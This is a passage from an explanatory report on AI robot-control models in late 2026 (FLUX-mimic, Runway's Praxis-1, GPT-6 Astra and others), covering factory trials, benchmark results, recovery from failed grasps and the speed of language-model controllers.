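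FLUX-mimic also connects the two networks more closely. In *mimic-video*, the whole decoder read one layer of a frozen video model. The version in the BMW study has as many decoder layers as backbone layers, and each reads the backbone layer at the same depth. Training on demonstrations changes the backbone as well, with the objective

*L*policy = *L*action + *λ*video *L*video.

Both parts are flow-matching errors like the one above, and *λ*video is 1, so predicting the movements and predicting the video count equally.

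Only the movements matter in the end, but continuing to train the backbone on video may keep it from gradually losing what it had learned about how scenes change. The BMW study tested the effect on the strut covers. The robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with both parts of the training objective, and in 13 without the video part. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. But this comparison covered only one task, and as far as the paper reports, each version was trained only once.

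### Reaction time and the Audi tests

FLUX-mimic also runs much faster than its predecessor. The backbone takes less than 80 milliseconds on one RTX 5090, a newer consumer graphics card, and Black Forest Labs reports a reaction time of 101 milliseconds for the complete robot system. *mimic-video* took about 13 times as long, 1.3 seconds, for its computation alone on the older card. A hand moving at half a metre per second now travels about 5 centimetres during the delay.

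Black Forest Labs attributes much of this to Self-Flow, because a network with better internal values can be smaller and just as capable. mimic also cut delays between the cameras, the model and the motors, and used real-time chunking, so the robot keeps moving while it computes. FLUX-mimic's video part also predicts less of the future, which probably helps. It covers 1.6 seconds in the BMW study, compared with about 11 seconds in *mimic-video*.

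Despite the 101-millisecond figure, the robot can take more than 0.6 seconds to respond to a slipping part, because it finishes eight actions before switching to a new chunk. Even so, FLUX-mimic removed a delay that would have made fast work with moving or slipping parts very difficult.

Audi was the first car manufacturer to try FLUX-mimic. Salivio (2026), in *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests*, reported in July that Audi was testing and deploying the model. According to Black Forest Labs' announcement, the factory work includes sorting parts into trays, inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures, assembling components, and handling soft parts such as seals and cables. Christoph Schneider of Audi's Production Lab says in the announcement that the robots did soft-part tasks that conventional robots couldn't. The announcement gives no success rates, working speeds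 or numbers of robots from Audi's factories, so we can't tell from it how well the robots worked.

A robot running FLUX-mimic tries again when it misses a grasp. Black Forest Labs argues that this ability must come from the backbone's knowledge of the world, since no set of demonstrations can cover every possible failure. The argument would be stronger if FLUX-mimic had never trained on recoveries, but Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether the model's demonstrations included any. In *mimic-one*, the operators recorded recoveries on purpose.

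### The BMW study

The most detailed evidence on FLUX-mimic comes from Chisari and colleagues, whose paper with BMW was posted as a preprint on 11 November 2026 and revised on 17 November. The researchers first watched manual work at car factories and found about 40 tasks that a robot might do. They dropped those that were too heavy, too delicate or out of the robots' reach, and recorded 31.

Most of the recordings, 218.9 hours, came from teleoperation. Another 76.8 hours came from people who did the work with their own hands while wearing gloves with cameras at the wrists and a camera on the chest. This footage contains no robot commands, so a policy can't learn directly from it which movements to make. It can still help a video model learn what the work looks like, and recording it doesn't require a robot. Eleven of the 31 tasks appear only in this footage.

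Four tasks served as the test:

- mounting a control unit on an aluminium bracket
- inserting a control unit into a rigid fixture
- placing foam strut covers in a row of slots
- routing a cable along a door panel and fixing it in three clips

Chisari and colleagues compared FLUX-mimic with two other policies. One was a small flow-matching policy with a pretrained image encoder, trained separately for each task. The other was Physical Intelligence's released π0.5, fine-tuned on the same tasks. All three used real-time chunking. The main robot had two Franka arms with dexterous hands, and a second robot had two Trossen arms with simple grippers. Each policy had 20 attempts per task, or 18 for the cable task.

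| Robot and task | Small policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: mounting on a bracket | 50% | 0% | 85% |
| Hands: inserting into a fixture | 35% | 30% | 85% |
| Hands: placing strut covers | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Hands: routing a cable | 55.6% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Grippers: mounting on a bracket | not compared here | 60% | 50% |
| Grippers: inserting into a fixture | not compared here | 60% | 70% |

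With hands, FLUX-mimic averaged 82.8 percent, the small policy 52.6 and π0.5 27.6. On the cable, FLUX-mimic succeeded 11 times out of 18, only once more than the small policy. With grippers, it tied with π0.5 at 24 successes out of 40.

That tie makes the results with hands harder to interpret. π0.5 had learned mostly from robots with grippers and had to learn to control the hands from these demonstrations alone. On the bracket task, it placed the metal piece and picked up the control unit but never completed the final, precise step. The unfamiliar hands therefore probably explain much of its deficit. The small policy had no earlier training with hands either and still did better than π0.5, so using a large model pretrained on the wrong kind of robot may even be a handicap.

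FLUX-mimic also had the advantage of a backbone already trained on all 296 hours of industrial video, including video of the four test tasks. Neither of the other policies had trained on this video. The study doesn't include a version of FLUX-mimic without this training, so it can't separate the benefit of using a video model from the benefit of training on video of the test tasks beforehand. For the same reason, it isn't clear how much the 76.8 hours from wearable cameras contributed. Even with this training, FLUX-mimic did not outperform π0.5 on the robot with grippers.

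In the strut-cover experiment that varied the amount of demonstration data, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, or 77.5 percent, with two hours of data. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 62 to 88 percent.

FLUX-mimic's advantage was clearest when demonstrations were scarce. With one hour of demonstrations, it succeeded 18 times out of 40, the small policy 3 times and π0.5 once. Chisari and colleagues also report that FLUX-mimic did better with eight hours of data than either competitor did with 32. It succeeded 38 times out of 40, compared with 28 for the small policy and 33 for π0.5. The lead over the small policy is convincing, but the lead over π0.5 could easily be luck.

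These tests took place in a dedicated cell with even lighting and a uniform background, which is easier for a policy than a busy production line. A 95 percent success rate still means one failure in every 20 attempts. If a robot placed one cover every 20 seconds, a person might have to step in about nine times an hour, unless the robot could correct its own errors.

### What is known about FLUX-mimic-x

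The model in the November speed test was FLUX-mimic-x, and no known public source describes how it differs from FLUX-mimic. Black Forest Labs' announcement doesn't mention it, and Chisari and colleagues describe only FLUX-mimic. The name suggests that the two models are closely related, but it is unclear whether mimic changed the backbone, the demonstrations, the training method or the robot. FLUX 3 Action, which Black Forest Labs released in September 2026, is a separate 7-billion-parameter model built on the same FLUX 3 backbone.

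The lack of a description of FLUX-mimic-x matters most for explaining its speed. The papers on *mimic-one*, *mimic-video* and FLUX-mimic all report how often the robot succeeded, and none reports how many tasks it completed per minute. FLUX-mimic's short reaction time makes fast work possible, but it doesn't by itself make a policy faster than its demonstrations. We can't tell whether mimic retimed the recorded demonstrations, used reinforcement learning, collected demonstrations from people who worked faster than a teleoperator can, or did something else.

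## September to November 2026: Runway's Praxis-1 and recovery from failed actions

Reports on the November robot tests also mention Praxis-1, a world action model that can reportedly recover from failed actions. A robot recovers when it detects that an action has failed and tries again without human help. Recovery could offset some of the unreliability of a fast policy such as FLUX-mimic-x, but retrying takes time.

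Runway, a New York company that makes video generators, introduced its Praxis-1 model on 30 September 2026 and released it on 11 November. The release includes the software for running and fine-tuning the model, and the licence allows commercial use.

### How Praxis-1 predicts video and movement together

According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model is a mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer with 27 billion parameters. A transformer is a network that splits its input into small pieces and works out how each relates to the others. Diffusion, which *mimic-one* also uses, removes noise step by step. A mixture-of-experts network has several specialised parts and uses only some of them for each calculation, so a prediction takes less computing than the total size suggests.

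Praxis-1 receives camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written task, and predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to imagine, fine tuned to act* calls this joint prediction. In its notation, a single policy *π* does the following:

*π*(*o*ₜ, *l*ₜ) → (*o*ₜ₊₁, …, *o*ₜ₊ₖ; *a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁),

where *o*ₜ is what the robot observes now, *l*ₜ is the instruction, the later *o*'s are the predicted observations and the *a*'s are the actions that should lead to them. *mimic-video*, in contrast, splits these two jobs between separate networks.

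Joint prediction helps keep the video and the movements consistent. If the predicted video shows the hand passing to the left of a cup, the predicted movements should take it there. The disadvantage, as with other world action models, is that predicting video takes a lot of computing resources. NVIDIA's leaderboard lists Praxis-1 as needing about 70 gigabytes of graphics memory. Runway says it also runs on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, so the version for that card presumably stores the model more compactly.

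Training starts with a large amount of general video, and developers then fine-tune the model for their own robot, cameras and tasks. They can adjust the whole network or use LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction. If *W* is one of the network's tables of parameters, LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the developer trains only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many.

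Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 to control a robot that had not appeared in its training data, a simulated version of the one for which Google built its RT-1 policy. Praxis-1 then succeeded in 80.0 percent of attempts on the SimplerEnv benchmark, compared with 52.4 percent for the original RT-1 policy. This is good evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to a new robot, but RT-1 dates from 2022 and is no longer a strong competitor.

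### Web video and robot video

Like mimic, Runway relies on video because robot recordings are scarce. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports an experiment on whether ordinary video is as useful as robot video. Runway trained models from scratch on 10 to 1,000 hours of video, either from the web or from teleoperated robots, then fine-tuned them and measured how far from the target they placed objects. With 1,000 hours, the average error was 16.1 centimetres for web video and 16.0 for robot video. The experiment used 93 pairs of evaluations, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

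Runway concludes that web video matches robot video for pretraining. The experiment supports this, but both models were fine-tuned afterwards, so it doesn't show that a robot can learn a job without demonstrations.

More video also helped only a little. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean software forum, estimates from Runway's graph that the error with 10 hours of video was about 18 centimetres. A hundred times as much video reduced the error by about 2 centimetres, or 1 centimetre for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, reducing the error to 10 centimetres would take about a billion hours of video. The trend might well be different for a larger model or better video, and the released Praxis-1 does place many objects correctly. But the graph alone is weak evidence for Runway's claim that the amount of general video is now the limit on a policy's performance.

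An average error of 16 centimetres would also be too large for most factory work. The average may include both accurate placements and attempts in which the robot never moved the object. A success rate would have shown whether it did.

### Trials on physical robots

Before the release, Noble Machines tried Praxis-1 on its legged humanoid robot, Standard Bots on its industrial arm, and Ultra on its two-armed robot that packs goods in warehouses. Only Noble Machines' results include numbers. After half an hour of examples, its robot picked up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container in 15 of 15 attempts, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026). It then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at clearing a messy pile of planks it had not seen before.

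Both results are encouraging because half an hour is very little data, but they are imprecise. A policy with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed in 15 out of 15 trials about one time in five, and 6 successes in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 83 percent.

Clearing a pile is harder than moving one plank partly because the robot has to succeed many times in a row. If it handles each plank correctly about 94 percent of the time, it will clear a pile of eight without a mistake about 60 percent of the time. A robot that recovers from dropped planks can match that rate with less reliable grasps.

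The planks results include no working times. Readers can't get them from the videos either, because Runway's September announcement shows the Noble Machines and Standard Bots robots at double speed.

Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026) reports a direct comparison of Praxis-1 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action on a real Franka arm, a robot common in research laboratories. Praxis-1 completed 88 of 100 attempts at simple tasks, and FLUX 3 Action completed 80. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least eight would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

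### RoboLab-120

The largest comparison between these models took place in simulation. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 120 household tasks in which a simulated Franka arm picks up objects and puts them elsewhere. The arm has a two-finger gripper, one camera on its wrist and another beside the workspace. An instruction might be to put an apple and an orange on the plate and then a banana in the bowl.

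Many older benchmarks train and test policies in nearly the same simulated scenes, so a policy can get a high score by learning the quirks of the simulator. Yang and colleagues avoided this by testing policies that had been fine-tuned only on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots. They also defined how difficult each task is:

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill.

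The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedural reasoning such as stacking, and 3 for turning objects or handling moving ones. Placing one mug upside down therefore scores 1 + 3 = 4. Scores up to 2 count as simple, 3 and 4 as moderate, and 5 or more as complex.

Each policy in the table below tried every task ten times, for a total of 1,200 attempts. Cosmos 3 Nano belongs to a family of NVIDIA models that process language, images, video, sound and actions together.

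| | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27.3 billion | 7 billion | 16 billion |
| All tasks | 46.2% | 42.9% | 36.8% |
| Simple tasks (640 attempts) | 46.9% | 49.1% | 40.6% |
| Moderate tasks (390 attempts) | 47.9% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Complex tasks (170 attempts) | 40.0% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Average hand speed | 6.72 cm/s | 7.36 cm/s | 7.13 cm/s |

Praxis-1 was the best world action model on the leaderboard but fifth overall. AMP1, which ranked first, uses a language model to control the robot and succeeded in 86.0 percent of 3,000 attempts.

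NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, a benchmark with real robots. This makes RoboLab useful for comparing policies, but a policy's success rate there doesn't show how often it will succeed at a particular job. Praxis-1 succeeded in fewer than half of the simulated attempts and in 88 percent of the simple tasks on the real arm.

### Is Praxis-1's lead more than luck?

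Praxis-1 succeeded 555 times and FLUX 3 Action 515 times, a lead of 3.3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of attempts by each policy. With rates of 0.4625 and 0.4292 and 1,200 attempts each, it comes to about 2.0 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.6 to 7.3 points. Because it includes zero, the lead doesn't exceed sampling error by the usual standard. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Praxis-1's lead of 9.5 points over Cosmos 3 Nano is far too large to be luck.

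The formula treats the 1,200 attempts as independent draws from one pool, although they are ten attempts at each of 120 tasks. Some tasks are easy for a policy and others are nearly impossible, so results from a rerun on the same tasks would vary less than the formula predicts. Praxis-1 would probably come out slightly ahead again in such a rerun. It's less clear that it would lead on 120 different tasks.

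The results by difficulty are more informative than the total. FLUX 3 Action did slightly better on simple tasks, but Praxis-1 succeeded in 45.5 percent of the moderate and complex attempts combined, compared with 35.9 percent for FLUX 3 Action. By the same formula, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because looking at several ways of splitting the results makes it easier to find a large gap. Still, Praxis-1 seems better at the harder tasks.

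One possible reason is that Praxis-1 recovers better from mistakes, since a longer task gives the robot more chances to make them. It might also understand complicated instructions better or drop fewer objects, and the leaderboard doesn't separate these explanations.

FLUX 3 Action's advantages are its size and speed. Its hand moved about 10 percent faster than Praxis-1's, but its success rate was lower, so the two models would complete about the same number of tasks per minute if both hands travelled equally far per attempt.

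Black Forest Labs also offers versions of FLUX 3 Action that give up some reliability for speed. World action models often use guidance, the technique SAIL uses to steer a new plan towards an old one. Guidance doubles the computing because it needs two estimates at every step. Black Forest Labs trained one version to produce the guided result directly. This version succeeded in 42.2 percent of attempts on RoboLab and takes about 0.10 seconds per prediction on a fast data-centre chip. The slimmed-down version, which removes all the noise in a single step, is about three times as fast but succeeded in only about 38 percent of attempts.

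A tenth of a second is short compared with the roughly two seconds of movement each prediction covers, so the more reliable version seems the better choice for slow tasks. The faster version makes more sense when objects move or the robot has a weaker chip.

### How a robot recovers

Recovery doesn't require a separate program that detects errors. It can come from the ordinary loop in which the robot looks, moves and looks again. Praxis-1 plans 1.6 seconds ahead, as Spider's Web describes, and makes a new plan after the robot has moved. Suppose it has to pick up a cup:

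1. The cameras show the cup in front of an open hand. The model predicts a video in which the fingers close around the cup and lift it, along with the movements for doing so.
2. The robot carries out these movements, but the cup slips and the hand rises empty.
3. New images show closed fingers in the air and the cup still on the table. The model makes its next prediction from these images, so the old prediction, in which the cup was in the hand, no longer matters.
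4. In the new prediction the hand opens and goes back down to the cup, because this is what usually follows such a scene in the recordings the model learned from. The robot carries out the matching movements and grasps the cup again.

The sample code in Runway's *Policy Model*, written for an earlier Runway policy, has the same loop, with no step that checks whether the last action worked. The policy responds to a failure only because the new images lead it to a different prediction.

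A policy therefore can't recover from a failure that its cameras don't show. The hand may hide the object, or a transparent cup may be hard to see. The model can also make a bad prediction when the new images show the failure clearly. If almost every lifted hand in the training recordings held an object, the model may predict that the empty hand will carry on to the shelf. A cup lying on its side may look unlike anything in the recordings, so the robot can get stuck or repeat a grasp that can't work.

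O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, raises a related doubt about whether world action models will keep working when unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong. Predicting again after each movement helps, but only if the next images arrive before the contact causes damage. A robot that carried out a full 1.6-second plan before looking again could push against a jammed part for more than a second.

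Pretraining on general video could help with recovery because people in ordinary videos also drop things and pick them up again. Teleoperated datasets probably contain fewer such moments unless the operators record them on purpose, as they did for *mimic-one*. The explanation is plausible because *ViPRA*, which also builds its policy on video prediction, shows a robot retrying failed grasps and adjusting when someone moves the object. To test it properly, researchers would have to fine-tune two policies on the same demonstrations, one with video pretraining and one without, and compare how often they recover.

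### What Runway shows of recovery

Runway's September announcement includes videos of four situations in which policies often fail: many nearly identical objects, cluttered tableware, transparent objects and cloth. It also shows a robot approaching a shelf, taking a book and putting it away. The November release post adds videos of tasks such as putting a comb in a bag and placing a mug upside down on a tray. No caption in either post describes a failed action and a retry, and neither post gives a recovery rate.

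Even a clip of a successful retry would be weak evidence of how often the robot recovers, because a company can choose its best recordings. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026) reports that Runway also acknowledges Praxis-1 has trouble with similar-looking objects, ambiguous instructions and long sequences of actions. Similar-looking objects are one of the four situations in the September videos, so Praxis-1 can evidently handle them sometimes, but the videos don't show how often it fails.

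RoboLab could supply a simple recovery rate, the share of attempts with a drop that still ended in success. It automatically records when a robot drops an object, grasps the wrong one or bumps into something, and counts an attempt as successful if the objects end up in the right places. Yang and colleagues show one attempt in which the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an unwanted orange in, but still completed the task. The leaderboard lists success rates, hand speed and smoothness of movement, but not the recovery rate.

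### What recovery does to throughput

Recovery makes a robot more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily make it complete more tasks per minute. If each attempt takes 15 seconds and succeeds 60 percent of the time, a robot that never retries completes 2.4 tasks per minute. Now suppose it notices 90 percent of its failures and retries once, with the same duration and chance of success.

Out of 100 tasks, 60 succeed at the first attempt. The robot detects 36 of the 40 failures and retries them, and 60 percent of these retries succeed, which adds 21.6 tasks. Reliability rises from 60 to 81.6 percent. But the robot makes 136 attempts for 100 tasks, so the average time per task rises from 15 to 20.4 seconds. Throughput stays at 2.4 successful tasks per minute (0.816 × 60 / 20.4).

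This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. If *p* is the chance of success, *T* the time per attempt and *r* the share of failures that the robot retries, then

reliability = *p*[1 + (1 − *p*)*r*],

average time = *T*[1 + (1 − *p*)*r*].

The same factor appears in both the chance of success and the average time, so it cancels and throughput remains *p*/*T*. A retry takes 15 seconds, which the robot could have spent on a new task with the same chance of success.

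Allowing more retries doesn't change this either. If the robot keeps trying until it succeeds or fails to notice a failure, reliability rises to 93.75 percent, but throughput stays at 2.4 per minute. The remaining 6.25 percent are failures the robot didn't notice, so only better detection or better grasps would reduce them.

Throughput does change if a retry differs from a first attempt. A fallen object may be harder to pick up, for example, but a robot that notices a missed grasp early doesn't have to finish the movement with an empty hand. The table applies both changes to the example above.

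| | Reliability | Average time | Tasks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 60.0% | 15.0 s | 2.40 |
| One retry, the same as a first attempt | 81.6% | 20.4 s | 2.40 |
| One retry that succeeds only 40% of the time | 74.4% | 20.4 s | 2.19 |
| One retry, with noticed first failures cut short after 5 seconds | 81.6% | 16.8 s | 2.91 |

Retries generally raise throughput if their chance of success divided by their duration is higher than for a first attempt. A policy that abandons failed grasps quickly can therefore be both faster and more reliable, but it loses time on unnecessary retries if it misclassifies good grasps as failures.

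These figures also assume that the robot can move straight on after a failure. If each failed task instead stops the line for 30 seconds while someone clears the part, the robot without retries averages 27 seconds per task and completes 1.33 tasks per minute. With one ordinary retry, it averages 25.9 seconds and completes 1.89 tasks per minute, about 42 percent more. The person also steps in for about 18 tasks in 100 instead of 40.

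## October and November 2026: how fast and reliable other AI-controlled robots were

Most of the robot tests that other groups published in October and November 2026 used general-purpose language models to control the robots. These models often picked the right object and moved it to the right place, but they took minutes to do tasks that people finish in seconds. FLUX-mimic-x's speed was therefore very unusual among that autumn's results, although several trained policies had already worked faster than their teleoperators in the laboratory.

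### How a language model controls a robot

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the use of language models to control robots back to SayCan, a Google system that came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT. In SayCan, a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate software turned each step into movement. In 2023 Google researchers made RT-2 by training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could output gripper positions itself. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, and its largest version could output only one to three commands a second.

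OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can also specify where a gripper should go, without any further training by the people who connect it to the robot. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, tested it and three other language models on a simulated benchmark called RoboColiseum. A program named Agent2Act connected each model to the robot in a loop:

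1. The language model receives camera images, the arm's measured position, the instruction and a record of its earlier actions. It can also request depth measurements.
2. It writes out an objective, target positions for the gripper, and what the cameras should show afterwards.
3. Agent2Act calculates joint angles that reach the target. If no joint angles do, it returns the plan for revision.
4. The robot moves a short way, and the language model compares the new images with the result it had predicted.

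Recovery is more explicit in Astra than in Praxis-1, where a new prediction replaces the old one. It also depends on the record of earlier actions. Astra put a block in a box in all four test layouts when it had that record, but failed in two of them without it, because the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placing movement.

### Half an hour per task

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) mentions an October test, AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models controlled physical robot arms in the company's lab. GPT-6 Astra reportedly came first across eight tasks, but the average task took about half an hour, nearly a hundred times as long as the human baseline, which works out to about 20 seconds.

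The meaning of that factor depends on whether the person steered the same arms remotely or used bare hands. If the person used bare hands, and teleoperation slows people down as much as Zhou and colleagues found, a teleoperator would have needed two to six minutes, and the language model would have been about 5 to 15 times slower.

Trained policies are much faster than language models, though the comparison is rough. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus and 28.4 minutes on another, RoboDojo. Vision-language-action policies from the starVLA family took about a ninth as long on LIBERO-Plus and less than a tenth as long on RoboDojo, under somewhat different conditions. On real robots, attempts with repeated corrections took up to about 20 minutes.

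The delay comes from the reasoning between movements. A language model writes its reasoning one token, or word fragment, at a time, and every token requires a pass through a very large network. Only then does it output the next movement. A trained policy such as FLUX-mimic produces no text, and each round of computing yields a whole action chunk. The time for a whole task is roughly

*N*(*t*model + *t*robot),

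where *N* is the number of decisions, *t*model is the computing time for each and *t*robot is the time the robot then spends moving.

On ten of RoboColiseum's instruction-following tasks, Astra averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 decisions per attempt. That is almost two minutes per decision, including time spent on sensor queries and simulation. FLUX-mimic switches to a new action chunk about every half second, so it would have replanned about 220 times in that time.

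The robot's own movement accounts for little of this. When Huang and colleagues had Astra set joint angles instead of gripper positions, it issued more than twice as many movement steps in a similar number of decisions, but its average time fell from 32.5 to 19.6 minutes. It completed eight of the ten tasks instead of nine. Astra took longer when it needed more decisions. Without a report on how the arm's actual movement differed from the requested movement, it needed about twice as many decisions and took 58 minutes.

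Simulations can hide these delays. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), simulated time advances only when the model sends an action, so two minutes of reasoning take no simulated time. This makes no difference when the robot is handling a block lying on a table, but a real part on a moving belt would be out of reach by the time the model acted. Success rates from such a simulation are a fair guide only for jobs in which nothing moves by itself.

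Language models also have trouble timing movements. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that the models proposed similar displacements however long the movement was supposed to last. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a four-legged robot ran for only five seconds when Astra controlled its gait directly at 50 commands a second, because the model couldn't keep up.

### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

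The fastest improvement that autumn came from these slow controllers. Playground combines results from many benchmarks, both real and simulated, into one rating per policy, on a scale like that of chess ratings. The odds that policy A outscores policy B on the same benchmark are

10^((*R*A − *R*B)/400),

where *R*A and *R*B are their ratings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, had a rating of 2051. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, stood at about 1250. The gap of about 800 points means odds of roughly 100 to 1.

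The leading policy's odds rose more than ninefold (about 380 points) between late August and late November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold (about 150 points) in the twelve months before that.

A small difference in skill can greatly change the odds of outscoring a rival, so a ninefold rise in those odds doesn't mean nine times as many completed tasks. If one policy succeeds in 52 percent of attempts on every benchmark and another in 50 percent, the first would come out ahead nearly every time, given enough attempts. Its rating would be far higher, although the difference would hardly matter in a factory. The odds also don't measure speed. A more direct measure is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 25 to 43 percent in the same three months, which is still a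 large gain for so short a period.

Most of the recent rise came from two language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points within eight days. Dedicated robot policies kept improving at the older pace, with the odds doubling about every five months.

Playground believes that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their language models for robots. Language models control robots by writing code, and across 21 models, those with higher coding scores mostly had higher robot ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating, however, was 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Training on robot tasks could plausibly explain the gap, but the public results don't identify the cause.

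On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in tokens. These figures appear to include the time and cost of failed attempts, because Playground projects that they will drop "purely by failing less". If so, at a 10 percent success rate, each attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50.

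Playground projects that if progress since September continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter, which works out to 12 minutes each. The faster projection is based on three months of data, and about three quarters of the rating gain in those months came from the eight days in November.

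Even the faster projection is only about one task every three minutes, while FLUX-mimic-x completed more than three a minute. The tasks were different, and the RoboDojo-RC ones may be much harder. But better success rates alone wouldn't bring a language model close to that pace, because it would also have to reason faster or less often.

### What each kind of controller does better

RoboColiseum shows the limits of language models' reliability. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps. The evaluators ran each language model once per case and gave it no task-specific hints. The other developers trained their policies in their own ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type.

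| Model | Type | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Robot policy | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Robot policy | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language model | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
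| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| DM0.5 | Robot policy | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Robot policy | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 65.0 |

The best four have almost equal overall scores but different strengths. Three of the language models beat every listed policy at following instructions and at spatial reasoning, such as putting an object to the left of another. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and inserting, the weakest listed policy scored more than 16 points higher than the best language model.

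Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to poor knowledge of how to grasp objects. When asked to hold a pot, Astra approached it at a bad angle, but it gripped both handles properly once the instructions explained how. All four language models scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp the rim until the attempt ran out of steps.

The same pattern appears on physical robots. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. On a real two-armed robot, it could slowly pick up cups and stack blocks, and it could fold a towel once it received depth measurements. It still failed at a longer garment-folding sequence.

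Astra has also had trouble with hands like mimic's. When Huang and colleagues let it set 20 finger-joint angles per hand in simulation, it never gripped a bowl firmly enough to stack it, even with extra information about where the fingers and palm were. It also failed to line up an Ethernet plug with its port in simulation. After training, Physical Intelligence's small reinforcement-learning networks could insert such a plug on a real robot faster than the company's teleoperators.

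Language models do better when the hard part is choosing or remembering. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared Astra with conventional control software on a real two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded in 90 percent of attempts and the conventional software in 30 percent. Each attempt cost about $5, and Toropov had to adapt the set-up to Astra's delays. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on the easier test, so much of its advantage seems to depend on controlling the arm directly.

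On RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that require memory of earlier events, a language model succeeded 92.1 percent of the time, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). People scored 90.5 percent using an interface that carried out the physical skills for them, so the result does not compare the model with a teleoperator. Many of the model's failures came from a task that depends on pressing a button at the right moment. The model sometimes pressed too late and sometimes touched the button while still getting into position.

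Neither language models nor vision-language-action policies are reliable on unfamiliar work. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a different benchmark with a nearly identical name, compared the two on the same tasks in 901 trials. They performed similarly, but even the best completed few tasks, and progress fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a hybrid in which Astra corrects the target and moves the gripper into a suitable position, and π0.5 carries out the movement. The hybrid succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. It used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 22.6 million when Astra controlled the robot alone, but that is still far too much reasoning for quick work.

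### Whole jobs in simulation

Two November benchmarks tested language models on longer jobs in simulation. Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 on 25 November. It gives each model control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice rounds, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. The score counts success and partial progress, but not speed.

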